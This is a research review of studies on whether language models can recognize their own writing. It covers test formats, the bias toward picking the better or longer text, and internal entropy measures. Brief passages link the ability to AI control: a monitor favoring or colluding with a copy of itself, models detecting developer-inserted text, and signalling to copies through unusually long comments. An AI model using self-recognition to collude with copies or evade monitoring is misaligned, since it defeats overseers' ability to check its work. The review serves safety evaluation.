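Their figures on predictability show how much easier it can be for a model to distinguish its text from a human's than from a closely related model's. Its own continuation was more predictable to Llama than the human one in 99% of the pairs from SAD, so a rule of choosing the more predictable text as its own would have been almost perfect. Against continuations by Llama's base model, the same rule would have been right in only 53% of pairs. The chat model did not seem to follow the rule in either case, since its answers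 had little relation to how predictable the texts were. But a future model that did could raise its SAD score dramatically while remaining close to chance against a closely related model.

Tests against human text are therefore better at ruling out reliable self-recognition than at establishing it. If a model understands the question and still cannot pick its own text over a person's, it is unlikely to do better against a similar chatbot's. But a model that scores 95% against human text may still fail to tell its own text from another chatbot's. When Bai and colleagues used text from ten models, only four ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely above chance. A benchmark could track self-recognition more directly by keeping SAD's format and replacing the human continuation with another current model's continuation of the same opening.

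## Tests against text written by other models

When the comparison text comes from another model, published results range from well above chance to well below it, sometimes for the same model. In a 2026 test on computer code, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out its own solution 84% of the time against one model and 32% of the time against another. Much of this variation comes from the quality or length of the other model's text, and from how readily a model labels text as its own, rather than from recognition.

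### News summaries

The best-known positive result is in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model. Each model summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then adjusted punctuation and opening capitals in the models' summaries to match the human ones, so that formatting would not reveal the author.

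In the pairwise format, the researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the two summaries. They report 73.5% accuracy for GPT-4, although their detailed results show average scores of 67.2% on XSUM and 74.7% on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 scored 53.5% and 48.1%, and Llama 2 scored 51.4% and 50.5%. The evidence for self-recognition without training therefore came mostly from GPT-4.

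GPT-4 could have done this well by picking whichever summary it rated higher. When the researchers asked which summary it preferred, its scores for its own were 70.5% and 91.2%. The weaker models also did worst against stronger ones, as picking by quality would predict. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. But GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, which fits this explanation less well. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for quality.

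The order of the summaries also affected the answers. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, across the recognition and preference questions. A model that always picks the first text is right half the time, regardless of any ability to recognize its own. Averaging the probabilities across both orders should still reveal a weak leaning toward its own text, but Llama 2 showed almost none.

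How researchers handle these reversals can change the result considerably. If they discard every pair on which GPT-4 reversed its choice, its accuracy is 78% on the remaining XSUM pairs and 96% on the remaining CNN/DailyMail pairs. This excludes the pairs that were hardest for GPT-4, which made up 31% of all XSUM pairs and 38% of all CNN/DailyMail pairs.

In the individual format, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, but the scoring method may have exaggerated its lead. The researchers divided a model's probability of "yes" for its own summary by the sum of that probability and the one for a rival's summary. A model that gives its own summary a 15% chance of being its own and a rival's 5% scores 15/(15 + 5) = 75%, even though it would answer "no" to both. A model that gives 95% and 85% has the same ten-point gap but scores only 53%. This method favors models that rarely claim authorship.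 GPT-4 very rarely claimed a summary, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim them all.

*Turing Mirror*, an earlier study from 2023 by Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on short fables. According to Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did better on that task than the more capable GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

### Security questions

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) designed a test that outsiders could run on commercial models without access to their probabilities. It was based on security questions, such as those that ask customers to name their kindergarten teacher. Ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, each wrote 500 questions meant to help it tell its own answers from other models'. All ten then answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers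 then showed each model a question with two, three or five answers and asked it to pick its own. They removed answers that named a model or its developer.

Many of the questions the models wrote required an arbitrary choice, such as inventing a character and giving it three powers. Such questions make sense if a model can predict its own choices. But the models did no better on their own questions than on those written by other models, so they apparently could not predict what would make their answers distinctive.

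Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition in any of the ten models. When Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 were shown one answer from each, both usually picked Claude 3 Opus's. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own only about 30% of the time. Across the ten models, weaker models tended to claim stronger models' answers, and the order of preference resembled public rankings of capability, with GPT-4 as the main exception.

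Two further experiments support the quality heuristic. When the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written, the pattern of choices was similar. When they paired answers to different questions and hid the questions, many models' scores moved toward 50%. Quality is harder to compare between answers to unrelated questions, but a model that recognized its own style should have kept much of its accuracy, because the answers had not changed.

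The heuristic may not explain the whole result. If Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 had judged quality identically, their scores against each other would have added up to 100%, but they add up to 118%. Recognition could explain some of the extra 18 points, but GPT-3.5 may also have been a less consistent judge, which would pull its score toward 50%.

Some models scored above 90% on particular questions, often because of an obvious habit. Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began by saying that an AI could not really help before going on to help. With answers limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus recognized 82% of its answers that had an introductory remark and 62% of those with neither a remark nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80% and 67%. High scores on single questions are also less impressive than they look, because each model compared the same answer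 of its own with nine rivals in both orders, so one unusual answer could produce 18 correct choices.

GPT-4 Turbo scored only 52% on answers without these clues, far below GPT-4's result on news summaries. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the summarization task, the short and structured texts, the smaller group of models or the different model versions could explain the conflict. The choice of comparison texts probably mattered too. The news test compared GPT-4's summaries mainly with those of weaker models and humans, so picking the better text usually meant picking its own. This strategy would work less often against Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. St. Amand and colleagues later traced the conflict to the quality heuristic and the format of the question.

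Developers have since replaced all the models in these early tests, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The tests' weaknesses still matter because later studies use the same formats.

### Habits of claiming or denying authorship

A model's answer to "did you write this?" depends on how strong the evidence seems and how much it requires to answer "yes". A model may answer "no" to every text because it can't tell them apart, or because it requires near-certainty, even if its own texts seem more familiar to it. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to compare how often it answers "yes" to its own text and to other text, look at its probabilities, or make it choose between two texts.

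In October 2025, Bai and colleagues reported what they called a consistent failure of self-recognition in ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models wrote 2,000 stories, technical explanations and opinion essays, half of them about 100 words long and half about 500. When asked whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, both below the 90% that a model would score by always answering "no".

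But a model can score below 90% and still recognize its own texts better than chance. If a model says "yes" to half of its own 100 texts and to a quarter of the other 900, its balanced accuracy is 62.5%, which is better than chance. Its raw accuracy is 72.5%, almost the same as the average for the longer texts. A model that says "no" to every text, making no attempt to identify its own, has a raw accuracy of 90%.

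The drop in accuracy on longer texts is also misleading as evidence against the likelihood-ratio argument, which predicts that longer texts should be easier to recognize. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that answered "yes" to most of the longer texts, so it must be the model that scored 11.4% on them, the lowest result. Its shift toward "yes" alone explains roughly 4 to 8 of the 10 points by which the average fell. Bai and colleagues note that Gemini reasoned at greater length about the longer texts, which may have given it more reasons to claim them as its own.

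GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never identified a text as their own, while GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half of the texts. GPT-5 leaned toward answering "no", reasoning that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition.

A model that has to name the author from a list of ten can't avoid the question by saying "no", but accuracy on this task was only about 10 to 11%, and guessing would give 10%. The models again answered mostly out of habit. As many as 97.7% of their guesses went to the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it would have appeared to recognize its own texts perfectly if the researchers had shown it no others.

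These failures also show that a model can identify itself correctly and still not recognize its own text. When Bai and colleagues asked the models "Who are you?", all named the correct family every time except GLM, which called itself Claude in half of its answers. Models also made mistakes about which models exist and how they write. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name on the grounds that no such model had been released. It also attributed a text by Gemini to Claude because the text contained the phrase "not merely", which Gemini used more than any other model.

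Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, measured these habits separately from recognition. Five models wrote solutions to short programming problems from three benchmarks. Each then judged single solutions, a third of which were its own, so a model that always said "no" would be right 66.7% of the time. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science problems, the results were:

| Model | "Yes" to its own code | "Yes" to others' code | Balanced accuracy | Raw accuracy |
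|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 6% | 49.5% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 35% | 51.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 58% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89% | 72% | 58.2% | 48.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest raw accuracy, and Grok 4 Fast tied for the lowest. Yet Grok was the only one of the five models to show a clear difference between its own code and other code. Balanced accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 58.2% across all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Only two of Grok's results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

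GPT-5 never answered "yes" for any of 1,668 solutions, and it declined to answer for another 5 to 10% of items, usually saying that it could not know. Its balanced accuracy of 50% therefore does not show whether it found its own code more familiar. Barkhordar and Thapa point out that a one-word answer hides differences in confidence. In the summary test, GPT-4 had also denied writing almost everything, but its probabilities differed slightly between its own text and other text.

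### Length and documentation in code

If GPT-5 could recognize its code and was only reluctant to say so, it should have done well when it had to choose which of two solutions was its own. Barkhordar and Thapa tested this on MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python problems. GPT-5 did well when the other solution came from Grok 4 Fast, but not when it came from Claude Haiku or Gemini. The table shows some of the 14 pairings and how often a model's own solution was the longer one.

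| Model choosing | Rival | Accuracy | Own solution longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 6% |

Accuracy rose with the share of pairs in which a model's own solution was longer (a correlation of 0.93 across the 14 pairings). Most models seemed to pick the longer and better documented solution as their own. As a result, models that write long solutions appeared good at recognizing themselves, and DeepSeek-V3, which writes short ones, scored below chance against every model it was paired with.

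GPT-5 appears to have relied on documentation more than on length. All its solutions included a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, but only 17% of Grok's did. When exactly one of the two solutions had a docstring, GPT-5 chose it 85% of the time. Claude Haiku and Gemini document nearly all their code, so docstrings rarely set their solutions apart from GPT-5's, and GPT-5 did no better than chance against them. Reluctance to claim authorship therefore doesn't explain its failure, at least on this task.

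The researchers then removed docstrings, comments and type annotations from the code and renamed local variables to labels such as v0 and v1. The edited programs still passed the same tests. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%, while DeepSeek's accuracy against GPT-5 rose from 30.5% to 56.5%. Matching text lengths had a similar effect on Llama 3 8B in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments.

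A simple classifier trained on labeled examples could still tell GPT-5's edited code from Grok's 93.9% of the time, so the models had enough information to do the task but did not use it. However, code with generic variable names may not look like any model's normal output, so the editing could also have disrupted real recognition. The remaining results are too imprecise to rule out small effects, since some of their margins of error extend as far as 14 points from chance.

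A preference for documented code can also look like favoritism. Barkhordar and Thapa asked models which of two solutions was better, without revealing which model wrote each. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude Haiku's 63% and 64% of the time. But Claude Haiku also favored documented code when neither solution was its own, and its apparent self-preference disappeared after the editing. Removing comments might therefore help a developer worried about a lenient monitor, even if the monitor does not recognize its own work. It would also remove an easy way for a model to signal to a copy of itself, such as writing unusually long comments.

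These results do not cover the strongest current models. GPT-5 was the only flagship among the five models that judged their own code, and OpenAI has since replaced it. xAI withdrew Grok 4 Fast during the study. Barkhordar and Thapa also used the newer GPT-5.3-Codex as a judge, but only of other models' code. The solutions were also short, averaging 7 to 20 lines on MBPP. A monitor would often review much longer programs, which contain more evidence of their author.

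### Recognizing a style but naming the wrong author

A model that scores far below 50% can distinguish two styles, because guessing would make it right about half the time. In one test, Barkhordar and Thapa showed GPT-5.3-Codex two solutions, told it that Claude Opus 4.6 had written one and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the other, and asked which was Claude's. It was right 7.8% of the time, so it had separated the solutions well but usually swapped the names.

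GPT-5.3-Codex may have relied on an outdated or overly general idea of how Claude models write. Claude Haiku 4.5 put docstrings in 98% of its MBPP solutions, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 257. Alternatively, the judge may have assigned the more polished solution to the model it considered stronger. A model could make either mistake about itself. For example, a model that believed it always documented its code might reject an undocumented solution it had written. Averaging such results with high scores from other pairings would produce a figure near 50% and hide the models' ability to tell the styles apart.

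A prompt can also make models seem better at identifying who wrote a solution than they are, as an earlier version of this test shows. The prompt named the two authors in the same order as their solutions, so the first name always belonged to the first solution. Eight of the ten runs with this prompt scored between 86% and 99%. After noticing the problem, the researchers discarded these results and randomized the order of the names. On one pair of models, scores reached 98.8% with the earlier prompt, but no judge exceeded 82% with the corrected one.

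### Finding another model's edits

*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging recent result, from a different kind of task. One model wrote a story, another changed part of it, and the first was asked to find the changed part. Across 36,000 stories and six models that were at the frontier at the time, accuracy was consistently better than chance. It varied considerably between pairs of models, and one model could be good at finding another's edits without the reverse being true.

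In this task, unlike most other tests, the rest of the story gives the model a long sample of its own writing, and it only has to find the part that doesn't fit. It can do this without knowing that it wrote the story, just as a careful reader might notice a paragraph by a different author in an unfamiliar novel. An edit could also stand out because it contradicts the plot or interrupts the flow. A model can therefore succeed at this task and still fail when asked directly, "did you write this?"

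The ability to find edits could still help a model notice text that developers have inserted for AI control, whether or not it recognizes the rest as its own. But Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as stories got longer and that edits near the beginning or end were the hardest to find. Showing that self-recognition helps with this task would require evidence that the model that wrote a story finds the edits more reliably than equally capable models that didn't write it.

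## Whether accuracy rises with capability once text quality is considered

More capable models score higher on self-recognition tests. In the broadest comparison so far, St. Amand and colleagues found that accuracy rises with a model's Elo score. But Elo scores are based on which answers people prefer, so high-scoring models also write better answers. A model that always claims the better of two texts as its own will seem to recognize itself more often as its writing improves. Little of the trend remains once the comparison accounts for text quality.

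### How the tests varied

St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models from seven developers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 24 configurations. The texts were answers to 250 requests in four areas: 100 requests from ordinary chatbot conversations, 50 articles to summarize, 50 sensitive questions (such as how to fake a bank statement) and 50 programming problems.

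The models judged the texts in both the pairwise and the individual format. The test also had two versions, which differed in where the text appeared. In one, a single user message contained the request, the candidate answers and the question about authorship. In the other, each answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, and the prompt then warned that another model's text might have replaced it. Only 13 models took this second version, which resembles the edits that some AI control methods make.

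Median accuracy was higher for pairs than for single texts, and higher when the text appeared in the user's turn. With pairs in the user's turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80% or more in every subject, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite fell significantly below chance in several subjects.

Most models scored much closer to 50% on single texts, and their ranking changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to eighth, and Qwen 3.0 80B from third to twelfth. Claude Opus 4.1 still did well on everything except code, while GPT-4.1 did well in all four subjects. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by changing the test format.

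### The quality heuristic

The correlation between Elo and pairwise accuracy ranged from 0.58 for summaries to 0.80 for sensitive questions. For single texts, it ranged from 0.29 for code to 0.65 for summaries. On their own, these figures look like good evidence that self-recognition grows with capability.

However, accuracy also depended on the rival. Models scored close to 100% against much weaker rivals and below 50% against stronger ones. A model can score well below 50% only if it systematically chooses the rival's text, as it would if it claimed whichever answer seemed better. Davidson and colleagues had earlier seen the same tendency with answers to security questions.

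St. Amand and colleagues measured this effect using the Elo gap, the judging model's Elo minus the rival's. For a given model and subject, the gap explained between 23% and 34% of the variation in accuracy. Quality may explain more, since Elo averages over many kinds of requests and only roughly indicates which of two particular answers is better.

The researchers also asked models to judge the quality of the same kinds of texts instead of their authorship. When comparing pairs, models that more often rated their own answers as better also more often identified them as their own. Depending on the subject, one rate explained between 61% and 89% of the variation in the other. The link was weaker for single texts, at 4% to 75%, though scores bunched near 50% would weaken any correlation.

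This second result may arise because models claim texts they like as their own, or because they like texts they recognize. The latter is plausible because training a model to recognize its own text makes it prefer that text more. The figures also compare averages for each model and subject, so they don't show that a model gave matching answers about the same pair. The scores below 50% are stronger evidence for the quality heuristic because recognizing one's own text cannot produce them.

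In the pairwise test with text in the user's turn, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points of Elo gap. Suppose a model with an Elo of 1,350 is right 60% of the time against rivals that also average 1,350. Its successor, with an Elo of 1,450, should be right about 75% of the time against the same rivals, even if it recognizes its own style no better. Against new rivals with an Elo of 1,450, its accuracy should fall back to 60%. This example assumes that improving the judging model has the same effect as weakening the rival, which is how St. Amand and colleagues estimated the 15 points.

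The effect is about as large as the quality heuristic predicts. On the standard Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, 14 percentage points more than half. A model that claimed whichever answer a typical voter would prefer should therefore gain about 14 percentage points of accuracy from that lead.

The heuristic could also account for much of the overall correlation between accuracy and capability. All the models faced largely the same rivals, so those with higher Elo scores had larger average Elo gaps over them. The lowest and highest scores were 242 points apart. At 15 percentage points of accuracy per 100 Elo points, the strongest model would be about 36 percentage points more accurate than the weakest, even if they had the same self-knowledge.

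The other tests produced smaller effects per 100 points of Elo gap:

- 9 percentage points for pairs in the assistant's turns
- 6 percentage points for single texts in the user's turn
- 5 percentage points for single texts in the assistant's turn

Scoring explains part of the difference between formats. Single texts are scored by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on its own texts and on the rival's, and only the accuracy on the rival's texts can change with the rival. Judging texts one at a time therefore doesn't remove the heuristic, since a model can still reject an answer because it seems too poor to be its own.

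### Accuracy against equally rated rivals

St. Amand and colleagues also used the relationship between accuracy and Elo gap to estimate each model's accuracy against a rival with the same Elo. One model had no Elo score, which left 23 configurations for the user's turn and 12 for the assistant's.

| Test | Estimated above 50% | 95% interval entirely above 50% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
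| Pairs, user's turn | 21 of 23 | 17 | 59.9% |
| Single texts, user's turn | 19 of 23 | 19 | 54.0% |
| Pairs, assistant's turns | 12 of 12 | 9 | 59.8% |
| Single texts, assistant's turn | 8 of 12 | 8 | 51.6% |

Most models therefore keep some advantage when the Elo gap is zero, but it is usually small. The highest estimates for pairs in the user's turn were 78.4% for Qwen 3.0 80B, 75.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.2% for Claude Opus 4.1. The first two each fell to 51.4% on single texts, where Opus 4.1 had the highest estimate at 61.5%. Opus 4.1 also led on single texts in the assistant's turn, with only 54.4%. Of the four tests, this last one comes closest to measuring whether a model would notice that its developer had replaced one of its answers.

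Even this advantage may not be self-recognition. Equal Elo scores mean that voters like two models about equally, but the judging model may rate their text differently. If its training rewarded long answers with many headings, it might both write such answers and rate them higher. The quality heuristic would then lead it to pick its own text over an equally popular model's. This could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.0 80B do so much better with pairs, although a pair also gives them more text.

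Length is another possible explanation. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for it, and Barkhordar and Thapa found that most models they tested tended to pick the longer of two programs as their own.

Some of the estimates also go beyond the data. Llama 3.1 8B has an estimated accuracy of 64.3% against a rival with the same Elo, but the closest rival it faced was 82 points higher. The 95% intervals may also be too narrow because they don't account for different models judging texts by the same rivals.

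### Whether the remaining advantage grows

St. Amand and colleagues' estimates for individual models show almost no sign that self-recognition grows with capability, as measured by Elo. Across the 23 configurations, the correlation between Elo and estimated accuracy against an equal rival is about 0.13 for pairs in the user's turn and −0.10 for single texts. Leaving out Llama 3.1 8B raises the first correlation to 0.24, which is still too small to distinguish from zero with so few models.

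Comparing models with their successors also shows no consistent improvement. Four pairs in the study come from the same family and are roughly the same tier:

| Older and newer model | Elo | Pairs, equal rival | Single texts, equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4.1 mini | 1317 → 1382 | 57.8% → 51.9% | 58.0% → 51.7% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.1 | 1345 → 1413 | 56.1% → 53.0% | 54.3% → 60.1% |
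| Claude Sonnet 3.7 → Sonnet 4.5 | 1386 → 1453 | 54.7% → 54.2% | 55.2% → 52.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B → Qwen 3.0 80B | 1302 → 1402 | 65.0% → 78.4% | 57.8% → 51.4% |

Only Qwen improved on pairs, and only GPT-4.1 improved on single texts. Yet against a fixed set of rivals, each successor would have gained about 10 to 15 percentage points in accuracy on pairs from its higher Elo alone. A developer that tested new models that way could easily mistake the gain for growing self-recognition.

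Larger models were not consistently more accurate. Across the three sizes of Llama 3.1, estimated accuracy on pairs fell with size, from 64.3% to 62.0% to 51.8%, though the 64.3% estimate is unreliable. But G. and Lindsey found that implicit recognition increases with size, so larger models may have more information about authorship without using it in their answers.

St. Amand and colleagues ran a more direct check by keeping only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other. The correlation between Elo and pairwise accuracy then dropped to between 0.03 and 0.27, depending on the subject. For single texts, it ranged from −0.47 for summaries to 0.48 for code. Few comparisons remain, and a larger share of them involve models from the same developer, whose texts may be unusually hard to tell apart. The check therefore gives little support to the idea that accuracy rises with capability,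 and only weak evidence that it doesn't.

A looser filter removed only those models more than 20 points weaker than the judging model, and left pairwise correlations of 0.11 to 0.46. But it kept the stronger models, whose text weak models tend to identify as their own, so the quality heuristic could still produce a correlation.

### Trends in other kinds of self-knowledge

Other abilities that involve self-knowledge might show how self-recognition will change as models improve. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) tested 17 models with two games in which writing a better answer than a rival doesn't help.

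The Delegate Game tests whether a model can predict which questions it is likely to answer correctly. The model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions, and the model is shown which ones the teammate got right. For each new question, the model can then either answer or pass it to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the pair's total correct answers, so the model should pass the teammate the questions it would probably get wrong itself.

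Models' choices correlated with whether they had answered the same questions correctly before the game, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty. The partial correlations were weak, at most about 0.3 to 0.5, but significantly stronger in more recent models.

The Second Chance Game is closer to self-recognition because it tests whether a model can predict what it would say. The model receives a question it has already answered, along with a statement that its answer was wrong and a request for a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer. A model that can predict that answer can avoid repeating it. Changing a prompt's wording can also change the answer, so Ackerman ran a control with a prompt stating only that the earlier response had been lost.

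Newer and larger models were more likely to change their answers when told they were wrong, but the effect was modest. Some models could have done this without predicting anything, for instance by answering more randomly. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 gave results on both sets of questions that such strategies could not explain. GPT-4o mini is a small model, so capability alone does not explain the results well, and Ackerman suggests that post-training plays a key role. Some of the checks also require a model's probabilities, which only four of the models returned in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games.

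The two games seem to measure separate skills. According to the interim report, GPT-4.1 was noticeably worse than GPT-4o at judging its own confidence, but both models passed the checks in the Second Chance Game. If a model improves at one kind of self-knowledge, that is therefore weak evidence that it has improved at another.

The three OpenAI models were also not consistently better at recognizing their own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated that, when the text was in the user's turn, all three were below average on pairs of texts and above average on single texts.

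### The newest models

Nobody appears to have published a self-recognition test of models released since mid-2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which asked models which AI had written a text but not whether they had written it themselves. The researchers generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers. They then gave five recent models one text at a time and asked them to name its author, without a list of candidates.

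| Model naming the author | Right developer, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right model, for all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.0% |

The quality heuristic probably doesn't explain the scores near 98%, because a model that attributed every good text to its own developer would be wrong about good texts from the other two. The scores are also much higher than in October 2025, when the ten models that Bai and colleagues tested were close to chance at naming an author. But the tasks differ, since Bai and colleagues asked for the exact model, which is still very difficult to identify.

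The three best models usually named an older model from the right developer. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for none by the 24 models from 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. This fits the argument that models learn their families' styles from published text, which always lags behind the newest model.

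A recent Claude model might therefore do very well at choosing between its own answer and an equally good one from GPT, but little better than guessing if the other answer came from an earlier Claude. It might also mistake text by some models outside its family for its own. These predictions are untested, but Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that those developers trained their models on Claude's outputs.

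General capability doesn't guarantee even the ability to name the developer. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate as Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but much worse at naming the developer. Accuracy at telling AI text from human text does rise closely with capability. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a general capability index and accuracy at judging who supplied both the wording and the ideas of a text.

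### How to measure a trend across generations

A better test would follow successive models of the same tier in one family, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5. Each model would get the same requests and the same questions about authorship, in both formats, and would judge its own new answers against answers from two sets of other models. One set would stay the same for every generation, and the other would change to include models with about the same Elo as the one being tested. If accuracy rose only against the fixed set, that would suggest the quality heuristic, while a rise against both would be better evidence of self-recognition.

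Comparing models with similar Elo scores would not be enough to control for text quality, because a model may favor its own style. Researchers could also ask the model which answer in each pair is better, in a separate conversation that doesn't mention authorship. The most useful pairs would be those in which it prefers the rival's answer. If the model relies on quality, it will claim the rival's answer as its own, but if it recognizes its own writing, it will claim the answer it likes less. Discarding every pair in which the model prefers its own answer could hide the ability researchers are trying to measure, since recognition may be why it prefers some of those answers.

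A newer model might also score higher because its writing has become more distinctive. To check for this, researchers could match the lengths of the texts and train a simple classifier on each generation's answers, as Barkhordar and Thapa did for code. If the classifier's accuracy rises as much as the model's, the task may just have become easier. Asking equally capable models from other families to identify the same author would show whether the author has an advantage in recognizing its own text. A developer worried about collusion, however, may not care whether a monitor recognizes a copy's work through self-knowledge or through general knowledge of its family's style.

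A test with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% between two generations would need about 1,500 independent pairs for each model. The 250 requests that St. Amand and colleagues used would yield 1,500 pairs if each model faced six well-matched rivals. But each of the model's own answers would appear in six pairs, so the pairs would not be independent, and a reliable test would need more requests.

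Researchers would also have to test each model while it is still available. St. Amand and colleagues report that several models they evaluated are no longer available from their original providers, and that some are now inaccessible. Saved answers can still serve as comparison text for later models, but researchers can't test whether an inaccessible model recognizes its own.

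## Measurements inside models of different sizes and training stages

Several of the ten models that Bai and colleagues tested almost never identified a text as their own, so their answers reveal little about whether they detected their own writing. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also record the probabilities and activations it produces as it reads, then check whether these differ between its own text and other authors' text.

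In the open models tested so far, internal measurements differ between a model's own outputs and other text, and in the main study the difference grows with model size and post-training. It is much harder to show that a model treats a text as its own and doesn't just predict it easily.

### Entropy and perplexity

Output entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If p is the probability of each token, the entropy in nats is:

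H = −Σ p log p

Suppose a model has read "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 95% and "Lyon" 5%. The entropy of this prediction is 0.20 nats. It would be 0.69 nats if the model gave each city 50%, and zero if the model were certain of one city.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of a text's tokens, so it also depends on which token comes next. If the sentence continues with "Paris", that token has a perplexity of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If it continues with "Lyon", the perplexity is 1/0.05, or 20. The entropy is 0.20 nats either way, because the model made the same prediction.

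### Certainty when reading one's own text

G. and Lindsey use low entropy as a sign of implicit recognition. Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. But web pages differ from chat answers in many ways besides who wrote them, and the model received them without the usual conversation markers.

The researchers therefore had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?" The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. They then gave each model all five sets of answers, presented as the assistant's turn. Every model had a lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

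Each of the five models was most certain when reading its own answers, which is strong evidence that certainty is linked to authorship. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, all five models should have been most certain when reading Llama's. If each model were equally likely to be most certain about any of the five models' answers, independently of the other readers, this pattern would occur by chance about once in 3,125 tries.

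The result also held when the researchers told all five models to write and read as a pirate or a scientist, so it does not depend on the default assistant's voice. Llama's base model did not show this preference for the chat version's answers.

### The effect of model size

G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with 11 chat models in four size groups. Models with about 2 billion parameters were no more certain about their own text than about other models' text, and sometimes slightly less. The advantage for a model's own text grew with each size group and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. A model that gives "Paris" a 95% probability is 0.2 nats less certain than one that gives it 100%.

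This is the most direct evidence that some form of self-recognition grows with model size, but the comparison favored the large models. Models of every size read answers by the same five large models, so a 2-billion-parameter model's own answers were compared with those of models more than ten times larger. If the small model's answers were clumsier and harder to predict, that could have canceled any advantage from having written them. A fairer test would compare each model with others of its own size.

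The size groups also contain different model families. Only Qwen has a model in all four, so differences in training could explain part of the trend. The 20 questions were all simple requests for explanations or advice, and G. and Lindsey acknowledge that the models they tested were much less capable than frontier models. They did not test agents, whose contexts mix the model's own text with large amounts of text from tools and documents.

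### The effect of training stages

The developers of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, published versions of it from each stage of training. G. and Lindsey had each version read its own answers and those of the five large models.

| Training completed | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without chat formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No advantage for its own text | No advantage for its own text |
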